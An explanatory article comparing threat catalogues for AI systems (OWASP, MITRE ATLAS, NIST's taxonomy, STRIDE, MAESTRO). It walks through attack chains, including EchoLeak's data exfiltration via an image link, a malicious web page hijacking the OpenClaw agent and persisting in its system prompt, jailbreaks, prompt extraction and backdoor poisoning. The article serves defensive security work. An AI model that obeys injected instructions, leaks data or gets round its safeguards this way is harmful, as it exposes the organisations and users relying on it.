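# Taxonomies and rankings of threats to deployed AI systems

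## What are threat catalogues for AI systems, and who publishes them?

A threat catalogue lists the ways someone or something could harm a deployed AI system or cause harm through it. Companies use these lists to decide what to test and what to fix first. The main publishers are the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that issues "Top 10" lists of security risks; MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that maintains ATLAS, a collection of attack techniques; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that has produced a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Some catalogues rank their entries, while others only sort or describe them.

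### What can go wrong with a company assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. The assistant reads an employee's e-mail and documents, answers questions about them and can send messages. It probably uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages in a store of mail and documents that seem relevant to the employee's question and inserts them into the prompt, the text the model receives. The prompt also contains the question and the developer's standing instructions. The model uses the whole prompt to write its answer.

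That arrangement lets the company update what the assistant draws on by changing the documents, without retraining the model. But the model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an outsider who can add text to the document store can also insert instructions into the prompt. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, traces many of the security problems of language-model applications to this shared channel.

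So a stranger might send the employee an e-mail that includes, among ordinary business text, a request to put confidential project files in the next answer. Days later, when the employee asks for a summary of the week's mail, the search component retrieves the message and the model follows the request. This is prompt injection, which is input that makes a language model follow instructions its developer did not intend. Researchers call it indirect when the instructions arrive in a document or message rather than from the user. One example in the NIST taxonomy is a mail assistant that forwards selected messages to an attacker.

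Someone could also tamper with the document store to change what the assistant tells people. If they plant a page with false bank details for a supplier, the assistant may give those details to someone in the finance department who asks where to send a payment. Poisoning is the general word for corrupting the data or model that a system learns or retrieves from. Vassilev and colleagues describe a research framework, Phantom, that steered a retrieval system's output with a single crafted document. Their glossary, however, limits "poisoning attacks" to the training stage, and they discuss a corrupted document store under indirect prompt injection. Readers who compare catalogues will often find the same event under two names.

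The assistant can also send messages. A system in which a model plans steps and carries them out with tools, such as a mail client or a web browser, is called an agent. Tools increase the harm that any bad instruction can do. A malicious e-mail could tell the assistant to send similar e-mails to everyone in the contact list, and each recipient's assistant could do the same, spreading the message like a computer worm. An assistant with permission to send or delete anything can also do damage without an attacker, by misreading an ordinary request. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs.

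### Threats, weaknesses, vulnerabilities and incidents

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw that made something close to the e-mail scenario possible in a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. This assistant can read the e-mail and files that the employee using it has access to. An outsider could exploit the flaw by sending the employee one e-mail containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about some internal matter, the instructions led it to write confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's own software then sent the data out when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot could not send e-mail on its own, so withholding that tool did not prevent the attack.

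Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration of the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed it in May. The public advisory followed on 11 June.

People in the field often use "threat", "weakness", "vulnerability" and "incident" loosely, but the EchoLeak case helps to distinguish them. The threat is that an outsider's text takes over an assistant and makes it give up data. Any assistant that reads incoming mail faces this threat. A weakness is a type of flaw that can occur in many products, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) numbers these types. A vulnerability is a particular flaw in a particular product. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list numbers these flaws, and EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711.

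Public databases classify the EchoLeak vulnerability under different weaknesses. GCVE (2025) lists it under CWE-74, a broad category for injection, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it under CWE-77, command injection. CWE-74 officially covers products that fail to neutralise "special elements" in their input, meaning characters or keywords with a fixed function in a programming language. The EchoLeak e-mail, however, consisted of plausible English sentences. As Reddy and Gujral point out, free-form language has no fixed structure that a program could check it against, so CWE-74 fits the outcome of the attack better than its cause.

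An incident is an event in which harm or a breach of security occurred. EchoLeak was not an incident by that definition. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and the GCVE entry lists exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral nonetheless call it an incident and the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to extract data from an AI system in production, though they also write that the private disclosure prevented harm. Anyone who ranks threats by counting incidents has to decide whether to include successful demonstrations against live products.

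It also matters who could fix the problem. The provider runs the model, the application developer builds a product on it, and the customer uses the product. In generative AI these are often separate organisations, as the NIST taxonomy notes, but one company can hold more than one role. Microsoft built and hosted Copilot, so it could fix the flaw on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install. When one running system serves several customers, each is a tenant, and a leak between tenants becomes a separate threat. Analysts look for threats at trust boundaries, where data passes between parties that do not trust each other. In EchoLeak, an outsider's text crossed a trust boundary when it entered the same prompt as the company's internal files.

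### Four kinds of publication

Security staff tend to call all the relevant publications "frameworks", though their purposes differ greatly. They include scoring systems as well as threat catalogues. The main scoring system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a single flaw from 0 to 10.

| Kind of publication | Question a reader brings to it | Main example | Typical readers |
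|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | What kinds of attack exist, and how do they relate to each other? | NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* | Researchers, writers of standards, auditors who need fixed terms |
| Knowledge base of attack techniques | How does an attacker actually proceed? | MITRE ATLAS | Security testers, developers reviewing a design |
| Ranked list | Which threats deserve attention first? | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Developers, security managers, buyers with questions for a supplier |
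| Scoring system | How bad is this flaw in this product? | CVSS | Teams deciding which repair comes first |

A taxonomy needs to state how it divides its subject. Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They want to provide a common language that other standards can use. They deliberately don't cover how organisations should decide what to build or use in light of these attacks, and they make no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable.

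MITRE describes ATLAS as a "living knowledge base" of tactics and techniques, where a tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack and a technique is a way of achieving it. In one case, somebody used a virus-sharing platform to submit many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, learned to misclassify that family. A tester whose own product learns from outside submissions can try the same attack on it. ATLAS includes techniques from both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security groups, so a technique's inclusion does not by itself show that criminals have used it.

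Development teams can also use ATLAS for threat modelling, which means examining a design for ways somebody might attack it. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends it for this, having found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. The recommendation is cautious, as Thoughtworks puts ATLAS in the "Assess" category of its technology survey, which is for things worth exploring.

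Ranked lists are shorter and more practical. OWASP (2026) wrote its current list of threats to language-model applications for developers, software architects, security teams and chief information security officers, and includes an explanation, attack scenarios and countermeasures. SC Media reported that prompt injection ranks first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. The ranking covers applications in general, so a firm whose assistant has no tools and only drafts text for a human to copy has much less reason to worry about excessive agency than its third place suggests.

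The entries of a ranked list can also overlap, which would be a defect in a taxonomy. Reddy and Gujral matched the steps of EchoLeak to five of the ten entries in OWASP's 2023 list: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and overreliance. Different people tallying attacks by entry could therefore count EchoLeak once or five times.

EchoLeak has two different scores, even though scores look more exact than rankings because each applies to one flaw in one product. The INCIBE entry lists 9.3 (critical), while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page last modified in February 2026, lists 7.5 (high). A repair team that fixes critical flaws first would prioritize EchoLeak differently depending on which page it consulted.

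A team may need several of these publications at once, so the publishers have begun to connect them with crosswalks, which are tables that match the entries of one catalogue with those of another. According to OWASP (2026), the new list has expanded mappings to NIST, ATLAS and CWE, and the project has also issued a separate crosswalk to established security, risk and compliance frameworks. This should particularly help auditors, who usually have to report against a standard that someone else chose.

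### Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them

Threat catalogues for deployed AI systems mainly cover attacks on the systems themselves. For example, someone might plant instructions in a company's mail so that its AI assistant leaks files, attacking the company through the assistant. The catalogues focus less on people who use a system that works as designed to harm others, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write a convincing letter to a pensioner.

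Attacking a chatbot is hard to separate from misusing it when the chatbot has safeguards. If it refuses to write the letter and the fraudster tricks it into complying, the fraudster attacks the system's restrictions and also harms someone outside the system. The NIST taxonomy lists this as a separate attacker's goal, "misuse enablement", which means circumventing technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. Vassilev and colleagues classify the methods of circumvention but not the particular harms that may follow. This works because much the same methods serve many kinds of misuse.

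Several collections of AI incidents mix attacks on AI systems with the use of AI to attack others. This matters to a company deciding how to protect its assistant, because a rising total could mean that attackers are compromising more assistants, or only that more criminals are using chatbots. The company has something to repair in its own product only in the first case.

Catalogues also differ in which other problems they cover. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, excludes conventional attacks on the servers and platforms where a model runs, leaving them to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. It also excludes failures that involve no adversary, such as inaccuracy. OWASP's 2026 list has an entry for misinformation, so it would cover a shop's chatbot inventing a refund policy, while NIST's taxonomy would not.

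### How the catalogues came about

OWASP's language-model list follows the format of its original Top 10, which covers web applications. According to CrowdStrike, a security company, the older list deals with injection flaws, authentication and access control, while the newer one deals with model behaviour, training influence and autonomous actions. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against ordinary computer systems, and released it in 2021 (Trend Micro, *MITRE ATLASとは何か*, 2025). In November 2023, MITRE announced that it and Microsoft had added material on generative AI in response to systems such as ChatGPT (MITRE, 2023).

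OWASP published its first list for language-model applications in 2023. NIST published its taxonomy in January 2024, under a report number dated 2023, and issued a revised edition in March 2025 with a restructured section on generative AI. OWASP (2025) said it created a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications because companies were moving agents from experiments into daily use. It released that list on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. The third version of the language-model list came out on 3 August 2026. Steve Wilson, who founded it, said that this time the project had tested its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents.

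The groups behind these catalogues overlap considerably. The review board for OWASP's agent list included representatives of NIST, and Apostol Vassilev of NIST and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, publicly praised the list on its release. Agreement between the catalogues on a threat is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had worked independently. Many contributors also work for companies that sell security products. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a co-leader of the agent list works at Tenable, and the OWASP project's newest sponsors include F5 and WitnessAI. These contributors are worth consulting because they see attacks and customers' systems at first hand, but their employers stand to gain when a threat they sell protection against ranks high on a list.

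## How do NIST and MITRE classify attacks on AI systems?

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by what attackers want and how much control over the system they need to achieve it, while MITRE's ATLAS sorts them by the step the attacker has reached. The same malicious e-mail will fall under different headings in the two, and often under more than one in each.

### How NIST divides the field

Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack along five dimensions. The first is the type of AI system, and the NIST document's two main chapters cover predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does when it marks a message. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images. The two overlap because a language model can also do predictive work, such as judging whether a customer's review is favourable. The predictive chapter is longer, at about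 30 pages compared with 21. Predictive systems still made up most industrial use when the current edition came out in March 2025, and researchers were already fooling spam filters in 2004.

An attack's stage is either training, when the model learns from data, or deployment, when it handles new inputs. Someone who corrupts the training data has to act early, perhaps months before the damage shows, while someone who disguises a malicious file to get past a finished detector can act at any time.

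Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals by adapting the three traditional concerns of computer security. An availability breakdown keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants instead of the one it should. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information. Security staff usually call this last concern confidentiality, but the research field prefers "privacy" and extends it to cover the model's own design. A competitor who copies a firm's model has therefore committed a privacy compromise, even if no personal data leaked. For generative systems, the classification includes a fourth goal, misuse.

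Six capabilities describe what an attacker of a predictive system might control. Four are control of the training data, the model, the inputs at deployment and the source code. The fifth, query access, means only that the attacker can send inputs and see the answers, as any customer of an online service can. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on attackers who can add training examples but can't choose their labels. This is the usual position in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform but antivirus software labels it.

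The attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the system, in a white-box attack, to little or nothing beyond the answers to queries, in a black-box attack, with gray-box attacks in between. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case, so a company reading about a new attack should check which kind it is. Keeping a model secret gives only partial protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model, work out an attack on it with full knowledge, and then use the same attack on the real target. Vassilev and colleagues describe many cases in which such attacks also work on the target.

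### Attacks on predictive systems

The chapter on predictive AI describes three families of attack. Evasion attacks alter an input so that a trained model misjudges it, poisoning attacks corrupt a model's training, and privacy attacks extract information. The table lists the main classes of attack, including energy-latency attacks, which fall outside these families.

| Attack class | Goal | What the attacker needs | Example |
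|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity | Control of an input, or query access | Black and white stickers on a road sign stop a vision system from recognising it |
| Energy-latency attack | Availability | Query access | Someone sends inputs that make the model use far more time and power than usual |
| Availability poisoning | Availability | Control of training data | Spam full of words from ordinary mail teaches a filter to block legitimate messages |
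| Targeted poisoning | Integrity | Control of training data | A few planted samples teach a malware detector to pass one particular program |
| Backdoor poisoning | Integrity | Control of training data and of later inputs | A classifier learns to give any picture with a small patch on it the label the attacker chose |
| Model poisoning | Availability or integrity | Control of the model or of updates to it | One of many organisations training a shared model sends in a harmful update |
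| Data reconstruction | Privacy | Access to the model or to published statistics | Someone works out individual census records from published totals |
| Membership inference | Privacy | Usually query access | An insurer learns that a named person's record was in a study of a rare disease |
| Property inference | Privacy | Query access or the model itself | A rival learns what share of a firm's training data came from one group of customers |
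| Model extraction | Privacy | Query access | A customer of a prediction service builds an approximate copy from its answers |

The taxonomy does not show how often attackers use each class of attack. Much of the evidence that Vassilev and colleagues review comes from laboratories, but they also collect real cases, in which attackers tend to use simpler methods than researchers do. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, when people were trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. They wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, a man from New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences through the same service.

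Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work the NIST taxonomy summarises, found much the same in a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. They went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images to evade it. These changes did not require the mathematical optimisation used in most research on evasion, so a firm that tests its product only against the methods in that research could miss the ones fraudsters use.

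Real cases of poisoning are rarer because the attacker needs some control over training. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay less than 24 hours after releasing it on Twitter in 2016 because users taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of e-mails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter. Like the VirusTotal service, these systems kept learning from outsiders after their release. A company can therefore make a reasonable first estimate of its exposure by checking whether its product retrains on data from outsiders.

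Two attacks with the same goal may also need different defences. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the output of a computation. Because it protects only the training data, it defends against membership inference and data reconstruction but not model extraction. It has also performed poorly in tests against property inference. A supplier that claims "protection against privacy attacks" therefore tells the buyer very little unless it names the class of attack.

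The document lists mitigations for each class, along with their limits. Vassilev and colleagues point out that nobody has proved the widely used learning algorithms secure, so the evidence for most defences comes from tests. Many defences fail when they are tested better. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences with attacks designed for each one. Adversarial training, which adds altered examples with correct labels to the training data, has resisted attacks better, but it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

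### Attacks on generative systems

The generative chapter also has three groups of attack, but it sorts them by how the attacker reaches the model. In a supply chain attack, the company receives a component that somebody has already corrupted, such as a free model that writes insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user. The third group is indirect prompt injection, as in the malicious e-mail to a company's assistant.

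A direct attack might aim to get past the model's safeguards. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attacker who draws a forbidden word out of keyboard characters, so that a chatbot answers a request it would have refused in plain English. They discuss this as a form of evasion in the chapter on predictive AI, although the target is a chatbot. Another direct attack, which the taxonomy calls prompt extraction, is to get a company's assistant to reveal the developer's standing instructions.

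Indirect prompt injection can serve any of the three traditional goals. An outsider could attack availability by sending an e-mail that makes an e-mail assistant stop whenever it tries to summarise the week's messages. An attacker could violate integrity by hiding text on a web page to make a shopping assistant recommend one brand whatever the customer wants. EchoLeak, which extracted confidential data from Copilot, is classed as a privacy attack.

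An index at the front of the document numbers each class of attack so that testers and auditors can cite it. The index is arranged by the attacker's goal, and a class is listed under every goal it can serve. For generative AI, 13 numbered classes take up 20 entries. Prompt injection appears four times, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, and indirect prompt injection appears three times. The index also lists "Supply chain attacks" alongside the four goals, although it is a route of attack, not a goal.

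The numbering is also inconsistent. Model poisoning has separate numbers for availability, integrity and the supply chain, while prompt injection has the same number everywhere. A company that files its test results by NIST number could tell the goal of a model poisoning attack from the number alone, but it would have to record the goal of a prompt injection attack separately. Anyone building a database on these numbers should also check NIST's publication page for Vassilev and colleagues, which has a June 2025 note about an error on the page where the index begins.

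### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS has a different structure because MITRE wanted to show how an attack unfolds. Its central table, the matrix, lists the tactics in order, with the techniques under each one. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Mitigations are countermeasures, each linked to the techniques it works against. Case studies describe particular attacks or demonstrations as a series of techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies in the November 2025 version, and MITRE has since added more.

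The entry for prompt injection, numbered AML.T0051, belongs to the tactic Execution, in which the attacker gets the system to carry out instructions. insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a copy of the entry, lists three sub-techniques: direct, indirect and triggered. MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect* defines the indirect version to include planted multimedia as well as text. In the triggered version, a user action or system event activates the planted instructions.

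MITRE's case studies have no counterpart in the NIST taxonomy. One of the most useful covers OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act on a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious web page could take over the agent, and MITRE (2026) included their demonstration in a rapid investigation of four OpenClaw cases.

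Before the agent does anything, the attacker writes the malicious text and tests it until it works reliably. ATLAS places this work under Resource Development, its tactic for preparations, and PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Crafting* reproduces the entry.

The attacker then gains Initial Access when the agent reads the web page. The text on the page imitates the special markers that OpenClaw uses to control the model, so the model treats it as a command and calls a tool that can run programs without restriction. The user sees none of this, and the attack has now reached Execution.

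The attacker's success so far would end with the session, so the program that the agent just ran adds instructions to the agent's future system prompts. This is Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold, and the closest technique in MITRE's table for OpenClaw is AI Agent Context Poisoning. The attacker can then send the agent new orders from a remote server, a stage that security staff call command and control.

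The attacker might then move to other stages in the table by collecting the passwords stored in the agent's settings (Credential Access), sending files out through its mail or messaging tools (Exfiltration), or having the agent delete data (Impact).

The sequence is useful to defenders because they can stop the attack at several stages. For Execution, MITRE recommends restricting which tools the agent may call while it is handling untrusted text. For Persistence, it suggests separating the component that reads outside material from the one with high privileges, and hardening the agent's memory. For Impact, it recommends having a person approve the agent's actions. A company that can't keep every malicious sentence away from its agent may still be able to stop the agent from deleting anything as a result. However, when MITRE published the table in February 2026, it had no mitigation yet for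 three techniques: malicious links, escape from the agent's enclosed environment onto the host computer, and changes to the agent's configuration.

The stages in the matrix are also less distinct than they appear. MITRE describes the relevant flaw in OpenClaw as outside text that injects instructions, which the agent then executes. It gives the same description for two Initial Access techniques and for prompt injection under Execution. In ordinary software, an attacker usually gains access and runs a program in separate steps, but both happen at once when a model follows injected instructions as soon as it reads them.

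### What technique maturity measures

The HiddenLayer attack was a demonstration, and readers of ATLAS need to be able to distinguish it from attacks criminals have carried out. In September 2025, MITRE added a field for this, called technique maturity, in version 5.0.0 of the data. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines technique maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile party has used it in a real incident.

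In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE rated every technique "Demonstrated" or higher. It rated supply-chain compromise and exfiltration through the agent's tools as "Realized", and most of the others, including data destruction, as "Demonstrated".

These levels grade the evidence for a technique, not its danger. A hospital might recover from a leak of some files but not from the loss of its patient records, so it would be a mistake to rank data destruction lower just because nobody has yet reported a criminal doing it through an agent. The definition of "Realized" also doesn't mention frequency. One incident in an obscure product is enough, so a technique used once shares a level with one that attackers use every week.

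MITRE staff encourage people to prioritise threats by maturity. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, present a new maturity filter on the ATLAS website as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats, and the OpenClaw investigation uses maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". This is partly reasonable, since an attack that has happened can happen again. But a technique's maturity grade also depends on whether anyone noticed the attack. An assistant that leaks a document may leave no trace that its owner would recognise, so techniques that cause such leaks will look less mature than those that take a service offline.

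A company needs to know how severe an attack would be as well as how likely it is. Vassilev and colleagues, following NIST's general approach to AI risk, measure risk by how much something threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. Technique maturity helps assess the threat but not the severity.

The grade can also differ between sources. Prompt injection is "Realized" in insidejob's copy of the ATLAS entry but "Demonstrated" in the OpenClaw table. A team that relies on the grade should record which version it consulted and whether the grade applied to AI systems in general or to one product.

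### Matching entries between the two schemes

NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's aims and capabilities, while MITRE classifies them by the steps the attacker takes, so their entries rarely match one to one. The HiddenLayer attack would fall under a single class in the NIST index, indirect prompt injection, perhaps with a note of the attacker's goal. Describing the same attack in MITRE's ATLAS requires at least three techniques.

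A single ATLAS entry can also cover several NIST classes. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Data Leakage* defines a technique in which prompts induce a model to reveal sensitive information, which may come from the training data, connected data sources, or other users. The NIST index has separate classes for these sources.

| Entry | Closest counterparts in the other scheme |
|---|---|
| NIST: indirect prompt injection | ATLAS: LLM Prompt Crafting, LLM Prompt Injection (indirect) and, depending on what follows, AI Agent Context Poisoning or Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
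| ATLAS: LLM Prompt Injection | NIST: prompt injection (under four goals) and indirect prompt injection (under three) |
| ATLAS: LLM Data Leakage | NIST: training data attacks, leaking information from user interactions, compromising connected resources |

The difference over data leakage matters because who should fix a leak depends on what leaked. If an assistant leaks its training data, whoever trained the model has to deal with it. If it leaks a connected mailbox, the application developer can limit what the assistant may read. If it leaks one customer's conversation to another, the fault probably lies in how the running system separates customers. A developer who sees only that a tester recorded "LLM Data Leakage" would not know who should fix the leak.

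NIST's arrangement has the opposite drawback, because it does not show how one attack can lead to another. Vassilev and colleagues write that model extraction is often a step towards another attack, since someone who has worked out a model's design can then mount stronger white-box attacks. They explain this in the text, but the index simply lists extraction under privacy. A company that did not mind rivals copying its spam filter might see that heading and ignore extraction attacks, although a copy would help spammers design messages that get past the filter.

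Attacks are easier to rule out with NIST's dimensions than with MITRE's ATLAS matrix. A firm that buys a finished model and never retrains it can set aside attacks that require control of its own training data, and ask its supplier about the rest. A technique's position in the ATLAS matrix does not show what access it requires, so the tester has to read its description to find out.

The mismatch also affects counts of attacks, much as the overlapping entries in OWASP's list do. One attack can add three or four techniques to a tally based on ATLAS but only one class to a tally based on NIST. An auditor can use a crosswalk to find related entries, but not to convert one set of counts into the other.

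### Criticisms of ATLAS's scope

ATLAS has attracted more complaints about its coverage than about its structure. Between them, the CORTEX paper of August 2025, which proposes a way of scoring AI risks, and Cisco's framework report of December 2025 object that ATLAS does not prioritise, that it relies on documented attacks, and that it gives little coverage to content safety and agent orchestration. MITRE has changed ATLAS considerably since August 2025, so some of these objections now apply less than others.

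The complaint about priorities is now only partly fair. MITRE added the maturity field a month after the CORTEX paper, and users can now filter the matrix by it. MITRE has also begun to single out the more important techniques. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, reports that the team mapped the attacks it investigated and deduced the "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on. Recurring techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, calls to the agent's tools and changes to its configuration.

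"Likeliest" is a strong word for that result, however, because it rests on four case studies of one product, all from security researchers and dated within ten days of each other. The researchers found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, planted a malicious add-on in a public registry, built a link that took over the computer of anyone who clicked on it, and, at HiddenLayer, wrote the malicious web page. The recurring techniques are therefore the ones researchers chose to try on a new agent in its first weeks of popularity. Criminals may well choose the same ones, but these cases don't show whether they do. MITRE has not ranked techniques by the harm they do, so a company still has to judge that itself.

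ATLAS relies on documented attacks by design. Even for the "Feasible" level, somebody must have made the technique work. This keeps speculation out of the matrix, which is one reason testers find it useful, but a company launching a new kind of product can't expect to find every threat to it there. MITRE has at least shortened the wait for new attacks to be published. It released the OpenClaw investigation six days after the date of the last case. People reviewing a design still have to think of untried attacks themselves.

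ATLAS is still open to the complaint about content safety, which concerns harmful output such as instructions for making a weapon or abuse aimed at a user. It mentions harmful content as one thing an attacker may seek through direct prompt injection, but its matrix is organized by the attacker's steps and does not classify the kinds of harm such output can do. The consultancy Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS Assess* recommends using ATLAS alongside AI safety practices rather than in place of them. That seems right, so a company with a public chatbot needs a separate list of what the chatbot must not say.

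MITRE has answered its critics most fully on agents, and ATLAS is no longer just a catalogue of attacks on image classifiers and spam filters. In the September 2025 release, MITRE and the security company Zenity added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents. They cover poisoning an agent's memory, altering its configuration and sending data out through its tools. The OpenClaw investigation identified seven more, and Cunningham and Dotter count over 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the collaboration with industry whose latest phase ended in April 2026.

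Orchestration is narrower, though. It means coordinating several agents that pass work to one another, whereas the additions of September 2025 and the OpenClaw table mostly deal with a single agent, its memory and its tools. Suppose an agent that reads incoming mail passes a planted instruction to a second agent that can make payments. A tester could record a prompt injection for the first agent and a tool call for the second, but none of those entries describes the step in between, when the second agent accepts the instruction because it came from another agent.

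## How are threats listed for applications and agents?

A team can find threats that ATLAS does not yet list by going through the components of its own design and the trust boundaries between them, and asking what could fail at each one. Security engineers worked this way long before companies used language models, and OWASP's list for agents came partly from the same kind of exercise.

### STRIDE applied to a small agent

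STRIDE is a set of six questions that Microsoft developed for ordinary software. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team using STRIDE draws the system as boxes, with arrows for the data that flows between them, marks the trust boundaries, and then considers all six kinds of threat at each box and arrow.

Suppose a mail assistant consists of a mailbox, a program that assembles the prompt, an outside provider's model, a tool that sends mail, and a log. Data crosses a trust boundary when a stranger's mail arrives, when the prompt goes to the provider, and when a message leaves the company.

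| Kind of threat | Question | What could fail in the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could someone pass as someone else? | A stranger signs an e-mail as the finance director, and the assistant's summary presents it as hers |
| Tampering | Could someone change data or a program? | Someone alters a supplier's bank details in a stored message |
| Repudiation | Could someone deny having done something? | The log shows that the assistant sent a message, but not whose words led to it |
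| Information disclosure | Could data reach someone who should not have it? | The assistant copies a confidential file into a reply to an outsider |
| Denial of service | Could someone stop the system from working? | A flood of very long messages uses up the month's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Could someone gain rights they do not have? | A stranger with no access to the mailbox gets the assistant to search it |

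A team working from a list of known attacks would probably miss the repudiation problem, because a log with too little detail does no harm until something else goes wrong. After an attack, though, the company would need the log to find out which message the instructions came from.

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE is a good starting point for agents but leaves out data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning. He adds that it handles autonomous behaviour poorly and does not explicitly consider interactions between agents. The complaint about poisoning seems too strong. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compares three threat-modelling methods with OWASP's list for language-model applications. The method inspired by STRIDE has no separate category for data poisoning, but an analyst can still record it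 as tampering. The complaint about autonomy holds up better, since the three methods gave limited support for threats from agentic behaviour. They were also weak on exposure of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and on unsafe use of a model's output by other software.

STRIDE also encourages a team to examine a system one part at a time, though the danger may come from a combination. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a rule of thumb that the researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An attacker can make any agent with all three properties leak data with a single injected prompt. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" turns this into a limit of two properties for any agent operating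 without human approval.

The mail assistant has all three. Its owner could apply Meta's rule by having an employee approve each outgoing message, but would also have to find every other way data could leave the system. In EchoLeak, for example, the data left through an image link. A team that drew only the mail tool on its diagram could wrongly conclude that it had complied with the rule.

### MAESTRO's layers

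To address these gaps, Huang presented MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, and the team looks for threats in each.

| Layer | What it contains | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying model | Demand exceeds the computing power available to the model |
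| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and retrieval | Someone steals data from the store |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A software library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | An attacker moves from one compromised server to others |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Logs expose confidential information |
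| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all the other layers, including security agents | An attacker corrupts a security agent's data so that it misses threats |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users and each other | A malicious agent poses as a legitimate service |

The example for the first layer comes from *Taking Maestro in Stride*, in which the security company Bishop Fox goes through the layers for an agent that books flights. The agent has access to outside vendors, a company's approval process and its employees' data, so a diagram of the model alone would omit much of what could fail.

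The layers can also show that a fix for one threat creates another. To address repudiation under STRIDE, the mail assistant's developers might log the full text of every message the model reads. When they considered MAESTRO's fifth layer, they would then see that anyone who can open the log can read confidential mail. They might decide to record only the sender, the time and a reference to the stored message.

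Many threats appear in more than one layer. Between them, Huang and Bishop Fox list some form of denial of service in each of the first five layers. The repetition helps when different teams run the model, the database and the servers, because each team gets its own item to check. It also makes the list long, with 13 threats in the seventh layer alone. Huang tells teams to prioritise threats by likelihood and impact in their own setting, so the layer numbers do not indicate importance.

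Layer numbers can also change between versions. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open peer review. It has ten layers in three domains, including layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management that apply across the others. A company that files its findings by layer number should therefore record which version it used.

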